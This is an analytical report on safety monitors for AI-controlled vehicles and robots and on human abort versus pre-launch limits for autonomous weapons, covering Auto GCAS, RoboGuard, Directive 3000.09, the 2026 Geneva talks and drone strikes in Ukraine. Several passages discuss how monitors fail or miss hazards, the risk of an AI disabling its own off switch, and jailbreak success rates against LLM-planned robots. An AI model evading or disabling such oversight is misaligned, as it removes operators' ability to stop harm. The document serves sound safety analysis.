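The best field evidence for automatic monitors comes from Auto GCAS, which monitors human pilots. The system continually predicts the path the jet would follow if it began to recover now, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. If the path would touch the terrain plus a safety buffer, the system takes over. On the F-16, its only manoeuvre is to roll the wings level and pull up at five times the force of gravity. Pilots know this manoeuvre from their training, and Hobbs and colleagues report that its familiarity made pilots more positive about the system.

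Timing was the main design problem, because pilots would not tolerate a system that took over while they were flying low on purpose. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they felt they had to. Engineers derived a limit of 1.5 seconds from their choices. If the system starts its recovery with less time than that to spare, an alert pilot would already have acted, so the recovery does not count as a nuisance.

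The U.S. Air Force reports that flight testing ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. The rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of trials, gives an upper bound of about 0.2% on the failure rate per pull-up under test conditions. The system entered service in 2014, and more than 600 F-16s had it by 2016.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The laboratory also claims that the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, and that such crashes cause three-quarters of F-16 deaths. The 98% is a developer's estimate, because the laboratory helped develop the system. The count of rescues is more reliable because the system has to record every activation, but a success rate would also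 require the number of crashes it failed to prevent. Other users have found the record convincing enough to adopt the system. The F-35 received it in 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will begin fitting it to two more types of jet.

The monitor's calculation uses the aircraft's path and the terrain, not who is flying, so a rescue should work equally well with an AI at the controls. However, human pilots normally avoid the ground on their own and need the monitor only when something has gone badly wrong. An AI trained to win dogfights might fly close to the limit all the time. The monitor would then act much more often, so its rare failures would cause more crashes.

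Auto GCAS also lacks final authority, because the pilot can interrupt a recovery or switch the system off. Its designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third. On an AI-directed aircraft, the same design would have to reserve the power to interrupt or switch off the system for a person and block the AI from using it.

### The AI-flown X-62A

The US Air Force has let AI fly the X-62A, a modified F-16 that belongs to its Test Pilot School. Safety pilots sit in the cockpit and can disengage the AI with a switch. MiGFlug's *AI Just Flew an F-16 Through a Real Missile Attack* reports more than 60 test flights between December 2022 and early 2026. In some, the AI flew within 2,000 feet of a human-piloted F-16. The missile in the title was simulated, and the AI evaded it. MiGFlug writes that the safety pilots never had to use the switch.

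MiGFlug sells jet flights to the public, and its blog is less reliable than an official flight record. Even if its count of 60 flights without an intervention is exact, that result is compatible with a need to intervene on up to about 5% of flights. The count also leaves out any corrections by the aircraft's automatic limits, so a badly behaved AI under a good monitor could produce the same record as a well-behaved one.

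The Air Force may also use AI for the rescue system. Defense Daily's *USAF Test Pilot School And Lockheed Martin Collaborate On Automatic SAM Avoidance* describes Have Remy, a project in which an AI would steer fighters away from surface-to-air missiles, much as Auto GCAS steers them away from the ground. A single predefined pull-up would not be enough because missiles, unlike mountains, manoeuvre. If the rescue system is itself a learned policy, the argument that the last layer is simple enough to verify no longer applies.

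### Two 2026 designs for groups of machines

In a swarm, every member can stay within its own limits while the group does something that nobody authorised. *Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2026) proposes a monitor for the messages that coordinate the group. AI programs would still interpret the mission and suggest actions. Each suggestion would go to a programmable chip as a short record containing the sender, the topic, a confidence value, a time stamp and an expiry time.

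The chip would release a joint action only if enough valid records, including a human approval for sensitive actions, arrived within a set period. A late approval would have no effect. These rules would be built into the circuit, so a fault in the AI software could not bypass them. At a lower level, separate electronics on each machine would limit its thrust and movement.

Borghoff and colleagues present this as a concept. They built no complete prototype and measured nothing, so their paper supports the logic of the design but provides no evidence about its speed or reliability. The chip also would not check whether the content of each record was accurate. If the AI mistook a tractor for a tank, its record could still pass every check on timing and authorisation. It is also unclear how the circuit could adapt when drones join or leave during a mission. In the group's earlier design, if a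 safeguard forces one machine to abort, the others carry on with their tasks.

*CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026) checks plans before the robots start to move. A person types or speaks an order, such as to find a target and signal on arrival. The system translates the order into English, and a safety classifier rejects it if it looks dangerous. A language model then turns the order into a behaviour tree, a branching plan of named actions and conditions. Finally, a parser, an ordinary program with fixed rules, rejects any plan that is malformed or uses an action that is not on an approved list.

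Majeed and Majid tested the system only in a simulator. They fine-tuned a language model on 2,063 artificial pairs of orders and plans, then tried it on 50 new ones. With no examples in the prompt, the parser accepted 72% of the plans, up from none before fine-tuning. With two examples, it accepted 98%.

These percentages measure how often the model writes a usable plan, not how often the plan is safe. The parser can't check whether a plan does what the person wanted, and a plan made entirely of approved actions could still send the swarm to the wrong place. Majeed and Majid did not test the safety classifier separately. They say a real deployment would also need geofences, emergency stops and run-time monitors.

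### Hazards that nobody specified

A monitor enforces only the limits that its designers wrote down. Auto GCAS prevents collisions with the ground, and a separate system has to prevent collisions with other aircraft. The vehicle monitor in the braking example would let the AI drive slowly and carefully into a closed street. Engineers can usually write exact rules for physical limits such as distance, speed and force. Rules such as "do not frighten anyone" or "do not mix dangerous chemicals" are much harder to express in terms of what sensors measure.

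RoboGuard, which Gao and colleagues describe, tries to enforce general safety rules on robots that follow plans from a language model. A second language model, isolated from the user's prompts, applies the rules to the robot's current map. If a person is standing in one area, for instance, it turns "do not harm anyone" into a ban on entering that area. A logic program then checks the plan against the ban. In tests with malicious prompts, RoboGuard cut the share of successful attacks from 92.3% to 2.3%, and attackers who adapted to it succeeded 2.5% to 5.2% of the time. These are good results, but the failure rate is still too high for a safety interlock. The logic check is exact, but it passes a harmful plan if the map omits the person.

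Even purely physical limits are hard to compute for complicated machines. One way to compute a safe set is to divide every variable into steps and check all the combinations. A vehicle on a straight road has two variables, position and speed, so 100 steps for each give 10,000 combinations. An arm with six joints has twelve variables, which give 10²⁴ combinations. That is too many to check, so engineers use approximations. A cautious approximation makes the monitor intervene when it doesn't need to, and a careless one weakens the guarantee. The case for a small, fully verified monitor is therefore strongest for vehicles and aircraft with a simple escape manoeuvre, and weaker for a humanoid robot in a kitchen.

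### Wrong data and shared faults

A monitor's decisions can be no better than the information it uses. The vehicle in the braking example needs 12 metres to stop from 10 metres per second on a dry road. It needs 18.7 metres on a wet road, where it might brake at only 3 metres per second squared. A monitor still set for a dry road would allow a speed of 10 metres per second with a person 15 metres ahead, and the vehicle would hit them.

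Auto GCAS depends on GPS and a digital terrain database, as AFRL notes, so it can't avoid an obstacle missing from the database. It also depends on the aircraft's other computers. In January 2026, a Taiwanese F-16 without the system crashed into the sea, and many people asked whether Auto GCAS would have saved the pilot. In NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), a former F-16 instructor cautioned that it might not have, because the system takes its data from the mission computer and can't act if that computer has failed.

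Auto GCAS is designed not to intervene when it detects a fault in its own data, because with a wrong reading of which way is up, it might roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. For a similar reason, the US Army's kill switch for drones does nothing when it loses power. In both cases the aircraft keeps flying without the protection, so somebody has to know that the protection is gone.

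Simplex has the same weakness in a more general form. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) stresses that Simplex's guarantee holds only if the backup controller and the switching logic run correctly in every control cycle. If they share a processor, memory or power supply with the AI, one fault can disable all of them. Separate hardware avoids this, but the AI and the monitor may still use the same camera. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore applies the Simplex idea to perception as well as control, in the hope that different algorithms or types of sensor will not miss the same obstacle.

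### False alarms and the off switch

Operators may switch off a monitor that intervenes too often. Suppose a warehouse vehicle's monitor makes ten checks a second and gives a false alarm once in 100,000 checks. An eight-hour shift contains 288,000 checks, so the vehicle would stop for no reason about three times a shift. To reduce these interruptions, its operators could disable the monitor or make it less sensitive, but a less sensitive monitor would miss more real dangers.

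The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on how much harm they do. Hobbs and colleagues compare Auto GCAS with lift doors. Doors that reopen for no reason cause little harm, so their designers can tolerate many false alarms to avoid crushing anyone. In a fighter, an unnecessary pull-up can ruin a mission. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

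The designers responded by keeping false alarms very rare and giving pilots two settings. The normal setting has safety buffers that suit most flying, and the other has smaller buffers for deliberate low-level flight but gives less protection. They also kept the off switch, which Hobbs and colleagues say was important in winning the pilots' trust.

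## The case for a human abort over every use of force

A computer can calculate whether a jet is about to hit the ground, but nobody knows how to write a rule it could use to determine whether an attack is lawful. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Stop Killer Robots campaign and many governments therefore want people to make that judgment. They argue that whoever uses a weapon must be able to understand what it will do, intervene while it operates and call off an attack.

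The demand for a human abort concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), these weapons do not have to use AI, and a drone's remote operator may make every targeting decision. But AI can make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict.

Since 2021 the ICRC has called for humans to supervise autonomous weapons and be able to intervene and deactivate them in time. In a working paper for the 2026 treaty talks, the ICRC (2026) recommends prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. This would rule out attacking a house that enemy soldiers are using for cover, although a human attacker might lawfully strike it. Stop Killer Robots (2026) also wants a ban on anti-personnel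 systems, and warns that diplomats' growing focus on legal compliance may lead them to play down human control.

### Law that depends on the moment

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires distinction, which means attacking only combatants and military objects and sparing soldiers who have surrendered. It also requires proportionality, which rules out an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Attackers must take feasible precautions to protect civilians, even after an attack has begun. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires them to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

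These judgments depend on facts that can change within minutes. Suppose a fuel truck is parked beside an artillery battery at ten o'clock. By eleven the battery has left, and villagers are queuing at the truck for fuel. A weapon that searches for military fuel trucks would find a match both times, but the attack might be lawful only at ten.

*Comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), by the British disarmament group Article 36, traces the difficulty to the "target profile", the general description that an autonomous weapon compares with its sensor readings. The user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the attack. A commander who launches the weapon has therefore assessed a type of truck rather than a particular one, and may never learn about any villagers nearby.

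One objection to requiring an abort is that artillery is lawful even though nobody can recall a shell. Article 57 does not explicitly require every weapon to be recallable. Supporters can answer that a gunner aims at a particular place and the shell usually lands within a minute or two, whereas an autonomous weapon might search a wide area for hours. This difference is a strong reason to require an abort for a long patrol over a town, but a much weaker one for a weapon that searches an empty field for thirty seconds.

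### The moral argument

Some opponents of autonomous weapons would object even to one that made fewer mistakes than soldiers. If the weapon kills someone because their shape and heat matched a profile, nobody has decided that this particular person should die. A soldier may hold fire out of pity, or because something about the scene looks wrong, even when the law permits the shot.

An abort only partly answers this objection, because an operator can watch twenty strikes, stop none of them, and allow twenty deaths without thinking about any of them. This helps explain why campaigners want to ban anti-personnel systems as well as require human control over other autonomous weapons.

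An abort can also be unfair to the operator. In *The Question of Swarms Control*, a study of military swarms, Verbruggen (2019) insists that people must remain accountable for what their weapons do, but asks whether it is just to place that burden on an operator struggling to control a swarm. If the abort button rarely works, the operator may be blamed for a strike they had little chance of stopping.

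### What an abort needs in practice

An abort requires a live two-way link that carries sensor data to the operator and the abort command to the weapon. The designer must decide what the weapon does if that link fails. If it continues the attack, people can no longer abort it, but if it breaks off, an enemy can defeat it by jamming the radio. A literal requirement for a human abort over every use of force means the weapon must break off, which leaves it vulnerable to jamming.

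The operator also needs a picture good enough to judge by. In a hypothetical example, a camera image 1,280 pixels wide covers 400 metres of ground, so each pixel covers about 31 centimetres. From above, a person is less than two pixels across, and the operator can't tell a rifle from a white flag. Zooming in until the image covers 40 metres makes the person about 16 pixels across but cuts out the surroundings. Someone running at 5 metres per second could then reach a target at the centre of the picture four seconds after entering it.

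Every weapon also reaches a point after which nobody can recall it. Suppose a small attack drone starts its dive 900 metres from the target and flies at 60 metres per second, hitting it 15 seconds later. The drone needs 300 metres, or 5 seconds, to turn away safely. The picture reaches the operator half a second late, the operator takes 3 seconds to recognise a problem and press the button, and the command takes another half-second to arrive.

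time in which a new danger can still stop the attack = 15 − 5 − 0.5 − 3 − 0.5 = 6 seconds

The operator can abort only in response to events in the first six seconds of the dive. If a child steps out of a doorway eight seconds before impact, the abort command arrives one second too late.

Finally, an aborted weapon needs somewhere to go. Crews who fire laser-guided missiles can choose a patch of empty ground in advance. If a civilian walks into view after launch, the crew moves the laser spot there, and the missile follows. A weapon that guides itself needs an equivalent, such as a holding pattern, a dumping ground or a way to make its warhead safe. In a crowded city, there may be no empty ground within reach.

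All four parts have to work during the same attack. If each works 95% of the time and they fail independently, the abort works about 81% of the time. A military that reports only how reliably its weapons receive the abort command has therefore tested only part of what the abort depends on.

### Why "meaningful human control" is hard to test

Campaigners usually call their goal "meaningful human control". The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase into the debate in 2013, and it caught on partly because almost anyone can agree with it. Verbruggen found that scholars used it in very different ways. Some meant the person's position in, on or out of the loop, and others meant the stages of an attack at which a person can interfere. Still others meant a legal mechanism for keeping humans responsible, or a design principle for preserving their moral responsibility.

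A weapon can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a commander who orders a twelve-hour autonomous patrol may remain legally responsible for all of it but have no way to intervene in the third hour.

The person who presses the button may also have little influence over what the weapon does. Verbruggen compares two American air-defence systems, Aegis, which protects warships, and the land-based Patriot. On Aegis, a person has to insert a physical key before a missile can fire, and commanders write limits for each new mission. Patriot operators choose from modes that the system's designers programmed in advance. Some analysts conclude that Aegis carries out the mission commander's intent, while Patriot carries out the intent of its designers and testers.

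According to Verbruggen, Russia has called the phrase politicising and the United States has called it divisive. Diplomats later tried "context-appropriate human judgement and control". *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, records the chair asking whether this wording would allow people to exercise control indirectly, for instance before the weapon selects a target. If it does, setting limits before launch would count as control, and the wording would not require an abort.

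Measurable conditions would settle more than another adjective for human control. The December 2025 draft from the United Nations Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, *Rolling text* (2025), proposed limits on the types of target, the duration and area of the operation, and the number of attacks that a weapon may carry out autonomously. An inspector could check whether a weapon's settings allowed it to operate for forty minutes or four hours, and to carry out three attacks or thirty.

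Under the same draft, states should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in a timely manner "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "and/or", a weapon that accepts no commands after launch but destroys itself after an hour would satisfy the clause. The draft also set no time limit for "timely", although in the diving-drone example a difference of one second decides whether the child lives.

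Campaigners also want users to understand the systems they operate. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) calls the user's functional understanding of a system a key component of meaningful control. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objects that the draft dropped an earlier requirement that effects be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible. These goals are sensible, but they also need tests. For example, an examiner could ask operators to predict what a weapon will do in unfamiliar situations and count how often they are right.

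### Why swarms strain human control

Verbruggen identifies four ways to control a swarm. Operators can switch between pre-programmed behaviours, change settings such as the spacing between members, steer selected members, or alter the environment the swarm responds to. For example, they can alter the environment by adding virtual "pheromones" that mark areas to explore or avoid, or simulated predators that drive members away.

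With most of these methods, the operator changes what individual members do and hopes for the right result from the group. Verbruggen expects "playbooks" of ready-made tactics to be the most common method on the battlefield. Playbooks are easier to use, but they are based on what their designers expected and may contain no suitable tactic when the situation changes.

Operators also struggle to form an accurate picture of a swarm. Its visible shape may not show how well it is performing, and when its members vote on what to do, people can't readily see the decision forming. The number of possible states grows very fast with the size of the swarm. If each drone can be searching, attacking or returning, ten drones have 59,049 possible states and twenty have about 3.5 billion.

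Communication with a swarm adds delay, because updates from every member need a lot of bandwidth and messages relayed through a leader take time. A late command can make matters worse. Verbruggen gives the example of a partly scattered swarm that breaks up further because it receives repeated orders to regroup. The operator can sometimes do better by waiting, which researchers call "neglect benevolence", but there is little time to wait when an abort has to take effect within seconds.

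A swarm may behave dangerously even if every drone in it follows its own rules, and Verbruggen cites researchers who warn that aborting the mission may then be difficult. She does not think verifying a whole swarm's behaviour is fundamentally impossible, and notes that engineers are working on it.

Her paper reviews other people's research, most of which used simulations or laboratory robots under favourable conditions. Much of it concerns steering a swarm towards a goal, which is harder than ordering every member to stop. The Army's kill switch avoided the problem of group behaviour by crashing each drone separately, but a swarm carrying explosives over a town may need a coordinated way to abort.

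### What states agreed in Geneva in 2026

Most of the diplomacy takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty adopted in 1980 that has protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a few states can block a rule that most want.

On 1 September 2026, a few days before the experts finished their work, Human Rights Watch urged them in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) to keep paragraph 36 of their draft. It listed a responsible chain of command, operational limits, human control over changes to the target and mission, and the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

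The experts adopted a non-binding report by consensus on the night of 4 September. It affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), but Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened it. The final version dropped references to ethics, to the design and development of weapons, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

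It is less clear whether the deactivation clause survived. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting the following week, the chair says that the adopted report specifies how people exercise control and includes relevant measures. Panama regrets the loss of measures on applying human judgment and control in practice. France says the missing elements include limits on a weapon changing its own mission parameters. Neither country mentions deactivation, which is at most weak evidence that the clause survived.

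The report also describes what counts as an autonomous weapon. In another United Nations transcript, from the last day of the experts' talks, the chair explains that the description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. On that reading, a manufacturer couldn't exclude a weapon just by saying its main purpose was something else.

The parties met again from 16 to 20 November. Before the conference, campaigners asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate binding rules (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Nearly 100 countries favoured such negotiations and the United States was among those opposed, according to a Swissinfo report reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026).

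The parties instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, A News reports. They settled on "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, welcomed the agreement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC called the agreement a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee a month earlier. For now, no treaty specifically requires a human abort on an autonomous weapon.

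### The reply that existing law suffices

Russia told the September meeting that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing reason for further restrictions. It accepted that human control helps ensure compliance, but wanted each state to choose the form of control. Russia also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war.

The United States likewise favours national guidelines over binding international rules. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the country sought flexibility on how people exercise judgment. US policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels" of human judgment. Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control.

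These states are right that using a new kind of weapon does not exempt anyone from the law. An attack on civilians is illegal whether a pilot or a program selects the target. A universal abort also has military drawbacks. It requires a communications link, which an enemy can try to jam, and a weapon defending a ship from missiles may have to fire before a person can review each shot.

Supporters of new rules answer that general duties don't specify what a manufacturer must build. In The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the experts' talks, describes their concern that humanitarian law places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines. For example, the duty to cancel an attack applies once the danger to civilians becomes apparent, but that danger may never become apparent to a commander whose weapon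 sends back no picture.

States that oppose new rules can reply that such a commander must judge more strictly before launch, and must not send the weapon anywhere civilians might appear. That would be a safeguard if the commander could confine the weapon tightly enough and predict what it would encounter there.

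## The case for limits fixed before launch

Supporters of pre-launch limits believe that a commander can control a weapon without being able to contact it, by deciding in advance what it may do.

The main argument for fixing limits before launch is that the radio link is the easiest part of an uncrewed weapon to attack. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, says that most of today's drones become useless once electronic warfare, terrain or distance cuts them off from their operators. The Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that Russian and Ukrainian forces jam the front so heavily that many radio-controlled drones fail before reaching their targets. The same jamming would defeat a weapon that aborts its attack when it loses contact. A radio link can also endanger the operator, because the enemy can trace the signals.

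Live control also takes people and time. CSIS counts three to six people behind a typical strike by one small drone, including a pilot, an engineer and a commander. The US military's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, warns that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a republished Bloomberg report. The doctrine also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official said in response to the report that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

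Commanders already answer for missiles that they cannot recall. An officer who fires a homing missile at a ship is responsible for choosing the target, the moment and the acceptable risk to others, and the law judges that decision on what the officer could know at launch. Supporters of limits fixed before launch want to judge the launch of an autonomous drone in the same way. They can add that a commander without a working drone may shell the area instead, which could hit a bus as easily as a tank.

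However, drones can sometimes withstand jamming without being autonomous. Russia has fielded large numbers of drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam, and has used mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay one another's signals. But a cable limits a drone's range, and a mesh still relies on radio signals. The argument for giving up the control link is therefore strongest for attacks far behind the front.

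### What a planner can fix in advance

A planner can limit the area, the duration, the type of target and the number of attacks, and can decide what the weapon does if it loses its link or finds nothing to attack.

An area limit is a geofence, so it is only as reliable as the weapon's navigation. If an enemy jams satellite positioning, the weapon has to estimate its position another way, such as by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain. If that estimate can be off by up to 300 metres, the planner has to draw the boundary 300 metres inside each edge of the permitted area. For a square one kilometre wide, that leaves a square 400 metres wide, or 16% of the original area.

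A time limit needs only a clock, and it caps how far a drone can travel. A drone that flies at 30 metres per second for 20 minutes can travel at most 36 kilometres through the air. With a steady tailwind of 10 metres per second, it could cover 48 kilometres over the ground. A timer is therefore reliable but limits distance only loosely, and it makes a good backup for a geofence.

A limit on target types relies on the software that recognises them. Suppose an area contains 5 military trucks and 500 civilian vehicles, and the software recognises 90% of the military trucks but mistakes 1% of the civilian vehicles for them. If it examined every vehicle once, it would on average match 4.5 military trucks and 5 civilian vehicles, so more than half of its matches would be wrong despite the 1% error rate. A planner can reduce the share of wrong matches by choosing an area with few civilian vehicles.

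The number of attacks is easy to limit for a single drone that destroys itself on impact. It is harder for a group without radio links, because the drones can't keep a shared count. If the planner wants no more than three strikes, the only sure method is to launch three drones.

A remotely operated drone that loses its signal may circle, return, land, finish an attack that a person has already ordered, or start searching for a target itself. If it is set to search, jamming turns it into an autonomous weapon, so the planner should judge it as one before launch.

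Finally, a weapon that reaches its limit without attacking needs a way to become harmless. Self-deactivation disables the fuze but leaves an intact drone with explosives inside, which somebody may find. Self-destruction prevents that but causes an explosion wherever the drone is. Either mechanism can fail. If 40 of 100 drones find no target and the mechanism fails in 5% of them, two armed drones remain.

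These limits restrain the AI only if its software can't alter them. The argument for keeping a factory stop circuit separate from the AI also applies to a weapon's timer and fuze lock.

### What US policy requires

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires enough testing to give confidence that a weapon will complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do so must end the attack or get further input from the operator before continuing, and without a link to the operator it can only end the attack.

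This rule doesn't set a maximum time or area, and it works only if the weapon detects that it has gone outside its limits. A drone that is 300 metres from where its navigation software places it may cross the boundary without triggering the rule.

The directive does not require every autonomous weapon to let a person stop an attack in progress. Trained operators must have clear procedures for switching system functions on and off, and the department's ethical principles call for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that behave in unintended ways. However, only "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons must, by definition, let a person step in and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable, and the directive also allows other kinds of autonomous weapon.

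The directive has no specific rule for lost communications. It doesn't say whether a weapon that has lost its link should continue, wait or return, and it doesn't mention self-destruction. It does list degraded communications and jamming among the possible causes of a "failure", and it requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. It explains that this means reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives.

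Under the more specific 2012 edition, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform that lost communications was not allowed to select and attack targets that no operator had chosen. The 2023 edition dropped that clause. A weapon designed to start choosing its own targets after losing its link would now count as autonomous, which generally means that three senior officials must approve it before formal development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive that review for urgent military need.

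The directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is also open to interpretation. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither edition makes clear what level is appropriate or who decides. Supporters of pre-launch limits can read the phrase as allowing a person to exercise all the judgment before launch.

Limits that nobody can correct in flight depend heavily on testing and on what the military learns from earlier missions. Before a weapon is fielded, the directive requires a monitoring regime to detect changes in how and where it operates. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office questioned ten officials about ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and three did not know whether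 their projects would have continuous monitoring after deployment. The sample is small, and some projects were at an early stage. Without continuous monitoring, a limit that failed on one mission could fail again on the next.

### The 2026 revision

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and review it every year after that. The memorandum promotes faster adoption of AI, but it also requires military AI to be controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Under a literal reading, a drone without a radio link doesn't meet that definition during its flight. The Pentagon could argue that such a drone does meet it over many missions, because engineers can correct the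 software between launches.

A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a hurried update could weaken existing safeguards, including geographical limits and the ability to terminate an attack. He also warned that an adversary might manipulate an autonomous weapon into hitting friendly troops or local civilians so that the host country would expel American forces. Planners who set limits to prevent accidents may not have planned for this kind of manipulation.

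It is unclear whether the Pentagon met its deadline. The update was still pending on 24 July, when *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for updating the directive's definitions. In October the Hindustan Times cited the existing definition and did not mention a new text, which is weak evidence that none had appeared. The Secretary must notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

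### Guidance to a target that a person chose

In most AI-guided attacks in Ukraine, an operator chooses a target on the video feed and marks it, and software steers the drone for the last few seconds, even if jamming cuts the link. Engineers call this terminal guidance, and soldiers call it last-mile autonomy. Amy McAuliffe, a specialist in weapons technology, writes in Salon that a Ukrainian drone struck a probable Russian tank this way in November 2025 after losing contact with its operator.

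Terminal guidance has become routine on both sides. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since January. In its tests that month, drones had to lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, claims that its guidance module raises hit rates two to five times. The module sells from $150, and the low price helps explain why such modules have spread.

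Terminal guidance needs only modest pre-launch limits, because a person has looked at the target shortly before impact. At an assumed speed of 25 metres per second, a drone covers 500 metres in 20 seconds. In that time, a civilian could still walk up to a targeted vehicle, or the software could switch its lock to a similar vehicle nearby, but the software has little time and few objects to mistake for the target.

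Directive 3000.09 similarly allows a semi-autonomous weapon to attack only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks qualifies as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. The directive also counts some fire-and-forget missiles that find their target after launch as semi-autonomous, provided that crews use tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker will detect only the chosen targets when it switches on. The crew sets the limit before launch through its timing and aim.

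A few drones, including Russia's V2U, go further. McAuliffe reports that Russia fielded the V2U, whose onboard computer can select targets, in early 2025, and that examples recovered late that year no longer carried equipment for contacting an operator. CSIS ranks the V2U as the closest anyone has come to full autonomy, but judges that nobody has yet fielded a drone that can do everything from planning its route to choosing how to strike.

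Ukraine has also claimed such a use. Mykhailo Fedorov, who was then or had formerly been its defence minister, said in July that a drone with no radio connection had chosen its own targets in occupied Crimea, although Ukraine had not mass-produced it. That is hard to reconcile with the Ukrainian defence ministry's rule that people verify targets in the final stages of an attack. Russia's stated position accommodates such drones more readily. Its officials define human control as the ability to alter or deactivate a weapon or to limit it, for instance by target type, and do not insist that a person verify each target.

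### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian fixed-wing drone flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia with about five others. According to a New York Times investigation that the Hindustan Times summarises, the drones carried cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator. Their operators had launched them towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line. As one of them approached, its software selected a target, most likely the station's propane tanks.

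Instead of hitting its target, the drone blew up against the wall of an apartment block where people had taken shelter. Three people died of their injuries: Oleksiy Svirin, 41, Roman Karpiy, 48, and Tetiana Bubynets, who was 19 and studying accounting.

Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which sell from $249, in two of the drones. The contents were not encrypted, so specialists could read the terrain images the drones used to navigate and the code that specified what to attack. The account relies largely on Ukrainian officers and investigators, but the wreckage supports its main technical claims, that no operator was in contact with the drone and that its software could choose an aim point.

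Experts disagree about how autonomous the attack was. Kateryna Bondar, who co-wrote *Defining Autonomy*, called it the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians with fully autonomous targeting. McAuliffe considers it less autonomous than that, because people selected the petrol station and the software picked only the final aim point. Under the US definitions, if the operators had chosen that station's tanks as the target, the software was guiding the drone to a specific group that people had selected. If they had sent the drone to the area to attack anything that looked like a propane tank, the software selected the target.

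On either reading, people had fixed an area and a type of target before launch, and those limits did not protect the people by the wall. The choice of area was partly at fault, because the station was close enough to homes for a near miss to kill. The rest was a failure of flight or aim, which can also happen with an ordinary missile. An operator with a live picture might have steered clear of the building or called off the attack, but nobody can tell from the wreckage whether the operator would have had time.

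### The tests near Bakhmut and in Sweden

The Ukrainian test near Bakhmut took place about two years before the strike on Zaporizhzhia. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in the opinion article *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that ten drones flew into a field and killed at least two Russian soldiers. The drones' maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said that AI identified the targets and that "we know everything will be dead" in the selected area. New Scientist and Ars Technica also reported the test in 2026, and Ars Technica described it as a one-time event.

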